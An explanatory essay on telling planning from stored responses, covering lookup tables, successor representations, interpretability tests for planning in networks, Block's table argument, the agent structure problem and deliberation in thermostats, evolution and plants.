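# Deliberation in simple decision examples: how to tell planning from stored responses in small systems

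## What deliberation means and how it can be tested

A system deliberates, or plans, when it forms candidate courses of action, judges them by their predicted consequences, and acts on that judgement. A reaction, by contrast, is a response produced without comparing alternatives, such as a knee jerk. Psychologists, neuroscientists and AI researchers have looked for deliberation in rats, people, game-playing programs and language models. It is hard to identify in all of them because a good stored response can look exactly like the result of a plan.

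Suppose two machines steer delivery carts through a small town. One has a map. At each junction, it lists the routes to the destination, adds up their lengths and takes the first turning of the shortest. The other has a table that gives the turning for every pairing of junction and destination, and it looks up the turning there. If the table is correct, the two carts always make the same turns. The machines then compute the same function (the same pairing of situations with actions) by different algorithms (procedures for getting from the situation to the action). Whether a machine deliberates depends on its algorithm, which a log of the carts' turns doesn't record.

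If a street is closed and somebody marks the closure on the map, the machine with the map finds another way round, while the other cart drives up to the barrier. A longer list could also pass this test if it had a line for every combination of closed streets. More generally, Harwood (2025) argues in *ruling out lookup tables* that a big enough list can reproduce any finite record of inputs and outputs, so the record alone can never rule out a list. A list can be ruled out if the program is too small to hold it. If a table holds *m* entries, counting inputs and outputs, and all of them are different, telling them apart takes about log₂ *m* bits each, so the table needs at least *m* log₂ *m* bits. (Where entry *i* appears *nᵢ* times, the bound is the sum of *nᵢ* log₂(*m*/*nᵢ*).) Harwood's example is a program one million bits long that seems to add a thousand zeros to the end of any string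 it receives. After about 31,500 correct answers, or about 63,000 distinct entries, a table would no longer fit in the program.

This rules out little besides a pure lookup table. A program may reduce its input to something simpler and then look up the response to that, and many short programs do no planning. One commenter on Harwood's post doubted that the distinction was worth drawing, since calculating a function is for most practical purposes a very good compression of the table. Harwood answered that two programs can agree on every input anyone has tried and still differ on the next one, and that their structure helps to predict how.

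Researchers in agent foundations, the theoretical study of goal-directed systems, care about the question for the same reason. A system that searches for ways to reach a goal may behave differently in new situations from one that repeats learned responses. In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Altair (2024) asks when agent-like behaviour implies an agent-like structure, with a world model, a planning module and a representation of values.

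### Policies, tables, caches and models

A policy is the rule that gives a system's action in each situation, regardless of what computes it. "Take an umbrella if it is raining" is a simple policy. A lookup table is a policy in the form of a list of situations and their actions, like a card beside an alarm panel that pairs each warning light with a button. A cache is a stored result of past experience or computation that the system reuses without working it out again. For example, a commuter can remember that the ring road is slow without recalling any particular traffic jam. A transition model is information about which situation follows from which action. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* gives the example of representing that a left turn at a certain intersection leads to Cedar Street.

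A model-free choice relies on cached values, while a model-based choice uses a transition model to compute consequences. *The role of reinforcement learning and value-based decision-making frameworks* gives the example of a person who stops at the same coffee shop every morning on the way to work, which is probably a model-free choice. If the shop closes for maintenance and the person works out that coffee at home will do, that choice is model-based. *Making better decisions in groups* uses the example of tic-tac-toe. Both kinds of player may well open in the centre square, but the model-free player does so because it has worked before, whereas the model-based player first imagines the opponent's next moves and assesses them.

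"Model-free" often describes how engineers trained a system such as a neural network, and then it means only that they supplied no transition model. When the trained system chooses actions, it may use cached values, or it may have learned to predict their consequences without anyone designing it to.

### Three conditions

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) study that possibility in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, and they needed a definition of planning that did not settle the answer in advance. They define plans as sequences of potential future actions, and say that a system plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. We can call these conditions formation, evaluation and influence. The cart with the map meets all three, but the cart with the list fails at formation because it represents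 only the next turning, never a route.

Many definitions in reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which systems learn from reward) are stricter and require an explicit world model that the system consults. MuZero, a game-playing program, meets this requirement because it runs a hand-written search procedure over a learned model of its game. Bush and colleagues drop the requirement. Under their definition, a system must predict the consequences of its actions, but the predictive information may be spread through a network with no component that an engineer could identify as the model. This seems the right choice for anyone investigating systems that nobody designed part by part, including animals. However, it makes any claim that a system plans depend entirely on evidence that it predicts. The definition also covers only planning at the moment of decision, so it excludes a system that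 rehearsed with a model during training and now acts from the resulting habits.

Nor do the conditions mention consciousness. Psychologists have often tied the two together: *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning* describes a contrast more than a century old between fast, habitual, unconscious responding and slow, conscious deliberation. But a route-finder can form, evaluate and follow plans whether or not it feels anything, and a researcher can check each condition without asking the system for a report of its experience. (A looser definition, on which it is enough to propose options, promote some over others and act on the result, lets in much simpler things, down to bacteria.)

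The conditions do not specify how many plans a system has to consider. A system that formed a single route, checked that it reached the destination and set off might technically satisfy them. Because deliberation in the ordinary sense involves comparing options, a separate test below covers evidence of rejected options.

### Tests that need only behaviour

Researchers use six kinds of test for deliberation, but a system that does not plan can pass any one of them. *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments* lists several strategies that can look like planning, including model-free learning, repeating what the animal did last time, and working memory. Animals may use these strategies alongside real planning.

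| Test | Procedure | Condition it bears on | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revaluation | Change what an outcome is worth, or where an action leads, and watch the next choice before any new practice | Evaluation | Behaviour |
| Extra-time | Allow more computation, give no new information, and see whether choices improve | Formation and evaluation | Behaviour |
| New-case | Present situations unlike those in training | Formation and evaluation, indirectly | Behaviour |
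| Readout | Try to decode future steps from the internal state | Formation | Inside |
| Intervention | Alter the internal representation of a future step and see whether behaviour follows | Influence | Inside |
| Alternatives | Look for options that the system represented, compared and dropped | Evaluation | Mostly inside |

Revaluation works as a test because a simple cache changes only with experience. Suppose the coffee drinker hears at breakfast that the shop has switched to terrible beans. Someone who combines that news with a model of the morning walk will go elsewhere that day, while someone relying on the cached value of "turn in at the shop" will keep going there until a few bad cups lower that value. The tester must therefore look at the very next choice, before experience corrects the cache.

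There is a cleverer cache that passes at least half of this test. Russek and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, discuss the successor representation, a stored table *M* of how much time a system can expect to spend in each later situation if it starts from a given one and carries on with its present policy. The value of situation *s* is then

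*V*(*s*) = Σ *M*(*s*, *s′*) *r*(*s′*),

the expected time in each later situation *s′* multiplied by what that situation is currently worth, *r*(*s′*), and added up. Worth enters as a separate factor. When it changes, one round of multiplication gives the correct new values under the same policy, as *Reward Bases* points out, and the system has laid out no route at all. The weak spot is in how *M* comes about:

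*M* = *I* + *γT* + *γ*²*T*² + …,

where *T* holds the probabilities of moving from one situation to another, *I* stands for the starting situation itself, and *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later visits. Move a street and *T* changes, but the stored *M* does not. So changing where an action leads is a harder test than changing what an outcome is worth. One could object that *M* is itself a prediction of consequences. It is, but an old one, averaged over past behaviour, and no candidate course of action appears in it.

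Improvement with extra time is evidence of planning, but not proof. Comparing routes takes work, so a planner with more time can compare more of them or follow them further, whereas a stored response should not get better with time. However, a cart that reads its list of stored responses slowly from the top, and goes straight ahead if time runs out, would also improve with extra time until it reaches the correct line. Bush and colleagues caution more generally that benefiting from extra computation is planning-like behaviour, which mechanisms other than planning could produce in the environments that researchers happen to study.

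A finite table fails on new cases it has no rows for, but a good rule of thumb can still succeed. Altair gives the example of mazes without loops, where "stay against the left wall" always leads to the end. A machine with only that rule would solve new mazes of any size without representing a route. The new-case test therefore needs cases where the plausible rules of thumb fail, so someone has to think of those rules first.

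### Tests that look inside

The remaining tests need access to the mechanism, which for most of the artificial systems in question is a neural network. A neural network calculates in stages, called layers. The input, such as a map, is encoded as a list of numbers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before, applies a simple fixed rule to each sum (for instance, turning negative results into zero) and passes the new list on. The last layer's numbers determine the action. Training adjusts the weights. The numbers in the middle are called activations, and they have no labels, so researchers have to find out empirically what they represent. Some networks, called recurrent, feed their activations back in and run the same layers again, which lets them do calculations with many steps. A language model, which writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, has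 a separate list of activations for each position in the text.

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a piece of information from a network's activations. To test whether a network represents the cart's turn three junctions ahead, the researcher records the activations in thousands of situations, notes what the cart later did in each, and fits a list of weights *w* for each possible answer. Given new activations *g*, the probe computes a score *w* · *g* for each answer (multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results) and picks the answer with the highest score. However, the probe may compute the answer itself from information about the input that remains in the activations. Bush and colleagues guard against this by keeping their probes very small and by training identical ones on the raw input as a baseline. Only the improvement of the activation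 probes over that baseline is evidence about the network.

A high margin shows that the information is present, but not that anything uses it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) studied rhyming couplets in three families of language models. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break could detect the rhyme that would end the second line, but only one of the models they tested relied on that information to write the line. The line break may simply have absorbed information from the word before it. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reports a related fault in a puzzle-playing network, where probes gave weight to parts of the network that merely varied together with the parts representing the path. A system can therefore pass the readout test without having a plan, because the probe may be detecting a by-product.

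Researchers have to intervene on the network to find out what it uses. In ablation, they set some activations to zero, or subtract a direction identified by a probe or similar tool, and see what goes wrong. The results can be hard to interpret, because removing a part can make the network fail for reasons unrelated to what that part does. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* when they suppressed a word that a model seemed to be working toward. The output sometimes became nonsense, and they classified those cases as "can't say".

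Activation patching is less disruptive. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, such as a map on which the cart will eventually turn left and one on which it will turn right, then repeats the left-turn run with a small part of the activations copied from the right-turn run. If the cart now turns right, that part carries information the choice depends on. Ma and Rui used an equivalent method to study rhymes.

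On its own, a successful intervention supports only the influence condition. If a cart follows a memorised route and someone overwrites the fourth turn, the cart will take the new turn just as a planner would, even though it never compared any options. Recent definitions of planning in language models have a similar gap. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, require an internal representation that causes a later word and also shapes the text leading up to it. Nainani and colleagues require that a future word be readable early, and that suppressing it change the next word, change at least one word in between, and remove the future word itself. Both definitions set demanding standards for formation and influence, but neither requires the model to have weighed one word against another.

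The alternatives test looks for that missing piece. Ideally, a researcher finds two or more candidate courses of action inside the system and shows that one was rejected because of where it led. An animal's hesitation at a fork may hint at this but does not establish it. A system that does not deliberate can also seem to pass the test. The model-free chooser in *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* keeps a cached value for each action in a lookup table and favours actions with high values. Because it represents and compares alternatives, a researcher who found those values side by side in a network could easily mistake them for deliberation. But the chooser does not predict where the actions lead, and revaluation reveals this at the next choice.

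## One two-step choice made by a table, a cache and a search

A game with two steps and four prizes is enough to compare a stored response with a plan. The player first presses Left or Right. Left opens box A, which holds prizes *a*₁ (worth 4) and *a*₂ (worth 0). Right opens box B, which holds prizes *b*₁ (worth 2) and *b*₂ (worth 3). The player takes one prize from the open box and the game ends. The prizes' values will change later, but at first the best route is Left and then *a*₁.

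Three programs play this game, and all of them press Left.

The fixed table has three rows, which give Left at the start, *a*₁ at A and *b*₂ at B. It contains no worths and nothing about where the buttons lead.

The search uses a transition model, which lists what each button opens and what each box holds, and the current worth of every prize. It works back from the prizes to calculate that the best prize at A is worth max(4, 0) = 4 and the best at B is worth max(2, 3) = 3, so it presses Left.

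The cache is a successor representation. Suppose it has played many games and has always taken *a*₁ at A and *b*₂ at B. From those games it keeps the stored table *M* described earlier, of the time it can expect to spend in each later situation. Pressing Left and pressing Right can count as situations too, so that each has its own row in *M*. Under the old habits, pressing Left leads to A and then to *a*₁, while pressing Right leads to B and then to *b*₂, each with probability 1. These probabilities make up *T*, and the series for *M* adds up to

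*M* = (*I* − *γT*)⁻¹, which gives the values *V* = *Mr*,

where *r* lists what every situation is currently worth. Since each game is short, *γ* can be 1 (no discounting), and the series stops at *I* + *T* + *T*². The row for Left then has a 1 under *a*₁ and a 0 under the other prizes, and the row for Right has a 1 under *b*₂ only. Nothing except a prize is worth anything, so

*V*(Left) = 1×4 + 0×0 + 0×2 + 0×3 = 4

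*V*(Right) = 0×4 + 0×0 + 0×2 + 1×3 = 3

and the cache presses Left as well.

### Three changes

A tester makes one change to the original game, enters it into the programs that can accept it, and watches the next press. The cache receives the new worths (a new *r*). The search receives the new worths and, if the buttons have changed, a new transition model. The fixed table cannot store either. There is no practice before the press, so *M* stays as it was.

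| Change to the original game | Fixed table | Cache | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Left | Left 4, Right 3: presses Left | Left max(4, 0) = 4, Right max(2, 3) = 3: presses Left |
| *a*₁ falls from 4 to 1 | Left | Left 1, Right 3: presses Right | Left max(1, 0) = 1, Right max(2, 3) = 3: presses Right |
| *b*₁ rises from 2 to 6 | Left | Left 4, Right 3: presses Left | Left max(4, 0) = 4, Right max(6, 3) = 6: presses Right |
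| Left and Right swap boxes | Left | Left 4, Right 3: presses Left | Left max(2, 3) = 3, Right max(4, 0) = 4: presses Right |

When *a*₁ loses its value, the cache performs as well as the search, because its row for Left still correctly records where Left leads. The value of that outcome is stored separately, and the tester has just corrected it.

The rise of *b*₁ is also only a change of worth, yet the cache misses it. The new *r* contains the 6, but the program never used to take *b*₁, so the row for Right has a 0 in that column, and 0×6 is 0. If the tester placed the program at B, it would take *b*₁ straight away, because the prize is one action away and the program's past choices don't affect the calculation there. From the start state, it still won't go to B. A successor representation therefore copes with changes of worth as long as the best choice further along the route stays the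 same.

After the swap, the row for Left still ends at *a*₁, although Left now opens B, so the cache selects Left and gets 3. This is why experimenters who look for successor representations in people test both changes in reward and changes in route.

A modified cache program could store values for the boxes (4 for A, 3 for B) and use an up-to-date model of the buttons to look one step ahead and find which box each button opens. It would then pass the swap test by pressing Right, but it would still fail when *b*₁ rises, because the 3 stored for B reflects the old habit. A system that passes the swap test may therefore be searching only one step ahead and relying on stored values after that.

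The result for *b*₁ also depends on how consistently the cache took the better prize in training. Suppose that one time in five it took the worse prize in whichever box it had opened. In the original game its values are 0.8×4 + 0.2×0 = 3.2 for Left and 0.8×3 + 0.2×2 = 2.8 for Right, so it presses Left like the others. When *b*₁ rises to 6, the value of Right becomes 0.8×3 + 0.2×6 = 3.6, and the cache switches. It passes the test meant to distinguish it from a search, without searching, because its past mistakes gave *b*₁ some weight in the table. The same happens at any slip rate between one in seven and one in three. Anyone who runs such a test on a real learner has to know what it did in training, because animals and people are seldom as consistent as the original cache.

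Some changes don't help distinguish the programs. If *a*₂ rises from 0 to 6, for example, all three correctly press Left. Three informative changes are also a weak test, since a program that presses at random gets all of them right one time in eight. A careful tester would try many more combinations. But if the tester uses only a limited range of worths, someone can write down every combination and its answer beforehand.

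### A table that passes every test

Each prize is worth a whole number from 0 to 6, so four prizes have 7⁴ = 2,401 possible combinations. A programmer runs the search on every combination and saves the answers in a table, where one row reads "4, 0, 2, 3: Left" and another reads "4, 0, 6, 3: Right". The answer is Left in 973 rows and Right in another 973. In the other 455, the best prizes tie and either button will do. The programmer then adds a second set of rows for when the buttons have swapped places, which brings the total to 4,802.

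This table takes the current worths and layout as input. It gives the right press after each of the three changes, and after every other change within the range, without practice. But when it chooses, it does not form a route or compare anything.

A prize worth 7 would expose the table, because the table has no row for that value. The programmer could have included 7, but the table would then need 8⁴ = 4,096 rows for each layout. The tester has to find a case that the programmer left out.

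The table grows much faster than the search as the game gets longer. A game with four presses in a row and sixteen prizes at the end has 7¹⁶ combinations, or about 3.3 × 10¹³, even without swaps. The search handles the same game with fifteen comparisons. If the table stores its answers in a fixed order, one bit each, it takes up about four terabytes, which fits on a large hard drive. One more press makes thirty-two prizes and about 1.1 × 10²⁷ rows, which would fill 138 trillion one-terabyte drives, while the search needs thirty-one comparisons.

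The programmer can shrink the table because only the better prize in each box matters in the four-prize game. A program that first finds the larger number at A and the larger number at B, and then looks up the pair, needs only 7 × 7 = 49 rows. This program already makes two of the search's three comparisons. If the programmer replaces the 49 rows with a direct comparison of the two numbers, the program makes all three and is now the search.

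### Block's argument and the reply from size

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) used a much larger table to argue against the idea behind the Turing Test, that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. In the test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person for a fixed time, say an hour, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which.

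To build Block's machine, a very large team lists every conversation that two parties could type in an hour in which one party's replies are all sensible. The team might choose the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. The judge's second sentence narrows the list further, and so on until the hour ends. Block calls this searching, though the machine only matches strings of text and never considers what a reply would lead to. It can answer anything sensibly, but in Block's view it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If that is right, two systems could behave identically in every possible situation even if only one of them is intelligent. The difference would lie in how they process information, a view Block calls psychologism.

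Block uses a chess example to answer the objection that he has merely changed the meaning of "intelligent". A player called Jones faces two grandmasters at once and plays well against both by relaying each one's moves to the other. Once we learn this, we can stop calling his play intelligent without redefining the word.

Philosophers have contested the argument. Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, holds that the machine's linguistic behaviour shows its lack of intelligence, so there is no need to appeal to its inner processes. McDermott (2013), in *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test*, objects that the huge table could be an "optimized" version of a computational model of a mind, produced by applying mechanical rules for transforming programs. Anyone who credits the original model with mental states should then credit the table with them too.

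The 2,401-row table was made this way, by mechanically transforming the search. Whatever one thinks about its mental states, the comparisons between routes happened while the programmer was filling in the rows, and none happen when the table plays. Whether the table deliberates is easier to settle than whether it is intelligent, because the definition of deliberation refers to a process. As with the two delivery carts, a list of choices is not enough to tell which program deliberates.

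Block argues that his table only has to be logically possible, even if it could never exist in practice. The claim that intelligence is a capacity to reply sensibly is a claim about a concept, he says, so a single conceivable counterexample refutes it. He calculates the table's size from the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words. If 10¹⁵ of them make sense, a figure Block admits is arbitrary, and an hour's conversation takes a hundred sentences, the table has 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries, more than the number of particles in the universe. He also speculates that if matter were infinitely divisible, the tapes holding the table might fit inside something the size of a human head.

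Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, works out how long a test a memorizing machine could pass under the laws of nature. He shortens his earlier estimate, which relied on the age of the universe, by accounting for the time signals take to travel. In his 2015 summary of that work, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence*, he puts the limit at a few seconds of conversation, assuming only the laws of physics.

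Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, points out that a lookup table can hold a conversation, but the resources it needs grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. This doesn't show that every program able to pass the Turing test needs resources that grow as fast, which is a much stronger claim. In the game with prizes, the equivalent claim is plainly false, since the search is tiny.

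Block considers amending the definition to say that an intelligent system gives sensible replies without an exponential explosion in the resources it needs. He objects that adopting the amendment would mean conceding his conclusion, because it puts a condition on what happens inside the system, and that the condition is hard to get right. If the system must avoid the explosion altogether, people may not qualify, since human thought may only postpone it for long enough to be useful. The search in the prize game wouldn't qualify either, because its comparisons roughly double with every extra press. If postponing the explosion is enough, some compact version of the table may qualify too.

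Block and his critics on size are largely answering different questions. A table that nobody could build can still be a counterexample to a definition of intelligence. But a researcher studying a particular rat or program can ignore a list of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries. The more relevant worry is a hybrid that Block mentions almost in passing, which combines a modest number of stored conversations with a bag of tricks. He had in mind Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist, a program of about two hundred lines that picked out key words such as "father" and returned a suitable question. It fooled people in short conversations, and no argument from size could have ruled it out.

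### From behaviour to structure

Researchers in agent foundations hope for a theorem that addresses the same problem. *Agent structure problem*, a page by the research group Dovetail, traces the problem to a short 2019 post by Scott Garrabrant and says it became popular after John Wentworth described his own version and offered a bounty for progress. Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, by which he meant something like a world model, a goal, and a search over possible outputs for one that the model predicts will reach the goal. He did not think the question was well specified, and he mostly doubted that anyone could define its terms in a way that made the answer both "yes" and useful.

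Garrabrant did not count a giant lookup table as a direct counterexample to his conjecture, because the only way to get a table that behaves like an agent may be to use an agent-like process to find it. His longer version of the conjecture therefore allows the architecture to be in the program, in the program's causal history, or in the process that brought the program to someone's attention. The last option covers the case of a short program that prints every possible table, good and bad. No search would have gone into that program, but somebody would still have to point out the good table.

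The 2,401-row table is a good example of this. The table does no searching, but a search produced every row. A table filled in by coin tosses would get all 1,946 rows without ties right about once in 10⁵⁸⁶ attempts, so anyone who finds a correct table can be confident that it came from a process with information about the game. Block had noticed the same fact about his own machine but drew the opposite lesson, that whatever intelligence the machine exhibits belongs to its programmers.

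Which lesson matters depends on what one wants to know. The origin of a table tells us little about what it will do next. If a prize is worth 7, the table has no entry for it, even though the programmer's search would have handled the case. Counting the search behind a table also risks including too much. The *Sphex* wasp repeats a fixed routine in response to a fixed stimulus, and one can describe natural selection over many generations as the search that produced that routine. If that counts, the conjecture is easier to defend, but it no longer distinguishes a wasp from a planner.

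Alex Altair's *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* concentrates on structure inside the program. Altair proposes running every policy in a large class in each of a varied class of environments for some length of time, then discarding the policies that perform badly. Lookup tables survive this, because for any policy that does well there could be a table with the same behaviour. So Altair adds a limit on description length. A table needs a row for every sequence of observations, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with time, so a long enough run makes the table exceed the limit. If a shorter policy has the same behaviour, its structure is whatever regularity made the shortening possible. (The 49-row program is a small instance.) If the limit is too tight, no policy that performs well will fit, so Altair suggests never setting it below the length of a genuine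 agent. One could also demand robustness by enlarging the class of environments until a table within the limit has too few rows to cover them.

Altair would like to find a function that takes how long a policy ran, how well it did and how short it is, and gives the minimum amount of agent structure it must have. He says this is not yet even a conjecture. The central terms in the formula, above all "degree of agent structure", are undefined. He also says that a disproof would be just as exciting, for example a family of policies that do perfectly in the long run with no agent structure.

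Later work has made progress on parts of this. Alfred Harwood, a member of Altair's team, produced the bound on table size described earlier, which quantifies the limit for a program of known length. Altair's list of related theorems that someone might prove included one that policies which perform well end up containing a model of their environment. A version of that theorem has since been proved.

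### What a capable agent's choices reveal

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, in the sense that someone can work out the model from the agent's choices. The result bears on an old dispute over the roboticist Rodney Brooks's proposal that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can arise without explicit representations of it.

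The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many situations and at least two actions, that the transition probabilities do not change over time, and that every situation can be reached from every other. The prize game would qualify if it restarted after each prize. The agent fully observes its current situation and receives a goal along with the history so far. The same history and goal always lead to the same action.

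A simple goal is to bring about some situation now, at the next step, or eventually. Longer goals string simple ones together in a fixed order, and the depth *n* is the number of steps in the longest string. Goals may also offer alternatives, such as "repair the machine or find an engineer". For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − *δ*) times the best chance that any policy could have, so *δ* is a permitted failure rate. Given all this, the agent's policy determines an estimate *P̂* of each transition probability *P*, with

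|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ).

In the proof, the estimate comes from giving the agent either-or goals and seeing which alternative it pursues. Suppose the Left button now opens A only seven times in ten. An experimenter asks the agent either to press Right first and then find A at most *k* times in ten presses of Left, or to press Left first and then find A more than *k* times in ten. (The first press only registers the choice.) When *k* = 6, the first alternative has a 35 per cent chance of success and the second has 65 per cent, so a perfect agent presses Left first. When *k* = 7, the chances are 62 and 38 per cent, so it presses Right first. The experimenter can infer from this switch that Left opens A about seven times in ten, without pressing the button.

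An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late, but longer goals reduce the error. For *P* = 0.7 and *δ* = 0.1, the bound on the error is about 0.23 at depth 10 and 0.07 at depth 100. In the original game every press has a certain result, so *P* is 0 or 1 and the bound is zero. Even an agent that usually fails reveals an accurate model if *δ* is below 1 and its goals are deep enough. Rare transitions are the exception. The error can be large compared with a very small *P*, so an imperfect agent may know almost nothing about them.

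Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must achieve in its next step, its policy puts no useful limits on the transition probabilities. Such an agent does not need a world model, so the argument that an agent must have one applies only to goals that span at least two steps.

No trained system will satisfy the assumption about failure rates for every goal, so Richens and colleagues tested what happens when one doesn't. They trained agents on records of random behaviour in a randomly generated environment with 20 situations and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem no longer guaranteed that the recovered models would be accurate. The models were still accurate on average, and their error fell roughly as 1/√*n*, as it does in the theorem. This is encouraging, but the environment was small.

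Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the assumptions. The agent may act partly at random, and it need not see the whole situation. For agents that randomise, the failure rate *δ* has to be below one half, because an agent can reach one half by tossing a fair coin. On an either-or goal like the one above, the coin-tosser succeeds half the time, which is never less than half of the best possible chance, and its choices contain no information about the environment. Below that threshold the error again shrinks as goals get deeper, though the estimate is worse than one from a deterministic agent. Cifuentes also shows that goals with only two alternative sequences are enough, so the agent has to handle far fewer goals. The number of possible goals of depth *n* is doubly exponential in *n*, while the number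 this version requires is singly exponential.

Richens and colleagues prove that a capable agent's policy encodes a model. They make no claim about the model's use, and they say the theorem does not show that the agent plans with it.

This is because the proof refers only to the policy, which is the same whatever computes it. If a search meets all the conditions and chooses based on its current situation and its progress towards the goal, its answers can be copied into a table with a row for every combination of the two. An experimenter who gives the table the same either-or goals will get the same first actions and recover the same model. A tiny version has two rows, "to reach A, press Left" and "to reach B, press Right". Anyone who knows that the rows are reliable can work out where the buttons lead, but a machine that only follows the rows neither makes this inference nor needs it.

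Richens and colleagues' statement that there is no "model-free path" to general agents should therefore be read as a claim about information. An agent that reaches many distant goals must have learned how its world works, even if nobody supplied those facts. It could still make each choice by retrieving a stored response.

The successor representation's table *M* was (*I* − *T*)⁻¹, so *T* = *I* − *M*⁻¹. Inverting *M* therefore recovers the exact transitions under the old habits, including that Left opens A and Right opens B. The cache thus contains an accurate transition model of the original game, but the program never inverts *M*. It multiplies two rows by the current worths and presses the button with the higher total, which is why it kept pressing Left when *b*₁ rose to 6.

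## Thermostats, bacteria, climbing plants and ant colonies

The cache in the prize game compared two buttons without following either through to a prize. That comparison counts as deliberation under a looser definition. Oliver Sourbut, who works on AI, applies such a definition to thermostats, plants, insects and evolution in *Deliberation Everywhere* (2022). Few of these have a brain, so intuitions about thinking are little help in deciding which of them deliberate, and we have to rely on the definition.

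### Propose, promote, act

Sourbut breaks a deliberation into three steps. The system generates candidate proposals, promotes some and demotes others by some criterion, and turns the result into activity. If *S* is the system's current state, *X* a proposal, *V* a weight and *A* an activity, the steps have these types (a type gives what goes into a step and what comes out):

Propose: *S* → Δ{*X*}

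Promote: *S* → {*X*} → {*V*}

Act: {*X* × *V*} → *A*

Curly brackets stand for a collection. In the first line, the state gives a collection of at least one proposal. The Δ allows for chance, so the same state may give different proposals. In the second line, the state and the collection give one weight per proposal. In the third, the proposals paired with their weights give the activity. For the delivery cart with a map, the state is the map, the junction and the destination. The proposals are routes, the weights come from their lengths, and the activity is the first turn on the shortest route.

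The cart weighs each route separately, but a system could also rank its proposals against each other without scoring them. The last step doesn't have to pick a single winner either. For example, a committee can act on its weights by moving money from one project to another without closing either.

A reaction is the trivial case, with exactly one proposal, so the system acts on it without any promotion. If this case counts, the scheme fits almost anything, even a rock. The scheme is therefore informative mainly about systems with two or more proposals, though it also raises the question of where a single good proposal came from.

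### From the thermostat to the ant colony

A thermostat set to 20 degrees in a room at 17 has one proposal, to turn the heating on. Nothing evaluates that proposal, and a switch carries it out. Sourbut classes this as a reaction because the thermostat adjusts without considering alternatives. The action leaves the device intact, so it can react again a minute later, and the repeated reactions keep the room near 20 degrees. Sourbut calls any system that repeats its procedure like this a controller.

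Suppose a second device predicts that in ten minutes the room will be at 18 degrees with the heating on and 16 with it off. It turns the heating on because 18 is closer to the target of 20. This device meets even the strict definition of deliberation, although its switching could match the thermostat's exactly. It gains nothing by deliberating, because no pattern of switching warms a cold room sooner than leaving the heating on. Comparing alternatives helps when it isn't obvious which action leads towards the goal.

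Gradient descent is the standard way to train a neural network. The training program measures the network's error on some examples and calculates the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the error fastest. It then moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. This change is the only proposal, and the program applies it without comparing it with any other. For example, with one weight *x* and an error of *x*², the slope at *x* = 3 is 6. A step of a tenth of the slope takes the weight to 2.4 and cuts the error from 9 to 5.76.

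By Sourbut's definition this is a reaction, but it becomes a small deliberation if the program compares three candidate steps before choosing one. Steps of a tenth, a half and nine tenths of the slope give weights of 2.4, 0 and −2.4, with errors of 5.76, 0 and 5.76, so the program keeps the second. Sourbut finds another small deliberation in the loop around the steps, where the program can either take one more step or stop, and usually continues by default.

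In natural selection, the proposals are the variants that mutation produces. Evaluation happens as the organisms live and reproduce, with some variants leaving more offspring than others. The same births make those variants more common, so evaluation, promotion and action are a single set of events. Usually no single variant takes over, and many persist in changed proportions. Sourbut treats one round of this as a deliberation, and evolution by natural selection as the controller that results from repeating it.

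So natural selection deliberates and gradient descent doesn't, yet under the right conditions they produce similar results, with natural selection using far more resources. Sourbut attributes this to the quality of their proposals. Mutation is close to symmetrical noise, and most of its proposals fail. The gradient already points downhill, so a single proposal from it can be better than the best of a great many mutations.

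A little geometry shows how large the advantage can be. A small step at an angle *θ* to the steepest descent reduces the error by cos *θ* times as much as a step of the same length straight down. A random direction therefore does at least half as well as the gradient if it falls within 60 degrees of it. In two dimensions, one random direction in three does so, and in three dimensions one in four. With ten weights to adjust it is about one in 17, and with a hundred about one in 20 million. (Real mutations don't spread evenly over all directions, so these figures only illustrate the problem.)

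Picking the best of many proposals also brings rapidly diminishing returns. If their quality follows a bell curve, the best of ten is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of a hundred about 2.5, and the best of a thousand about 3.2. Sourbut's example is a person who picks the best of several outputs from a generative AI model. The model only reacts each time, but together with the person it forms a system that deliberates. A single output from a model whose average was 2.5 standard deviations higher would be about as good, on average, as the best of a hundred from the original, so good results are weak evidence that a system compared anything.

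Climbing plants wave their tendrils and shoots as they grow. Each direction of growth is a proposed route. The plant evaluates it by contact with a firm support and by the light available there, then acts on the result by growing further, latching on or coiling. Sourbut considers this at least as deliberative as natural selection, and it can produce large results within days. Having only two or three dimensions to explore helps, but moss creeping up a tree explores the same space much more slowly. The difference again seems to lie in the proposals, because tendrils grow mostly upward and bend towards light, and a stem has a direction, so it tends not to double back.

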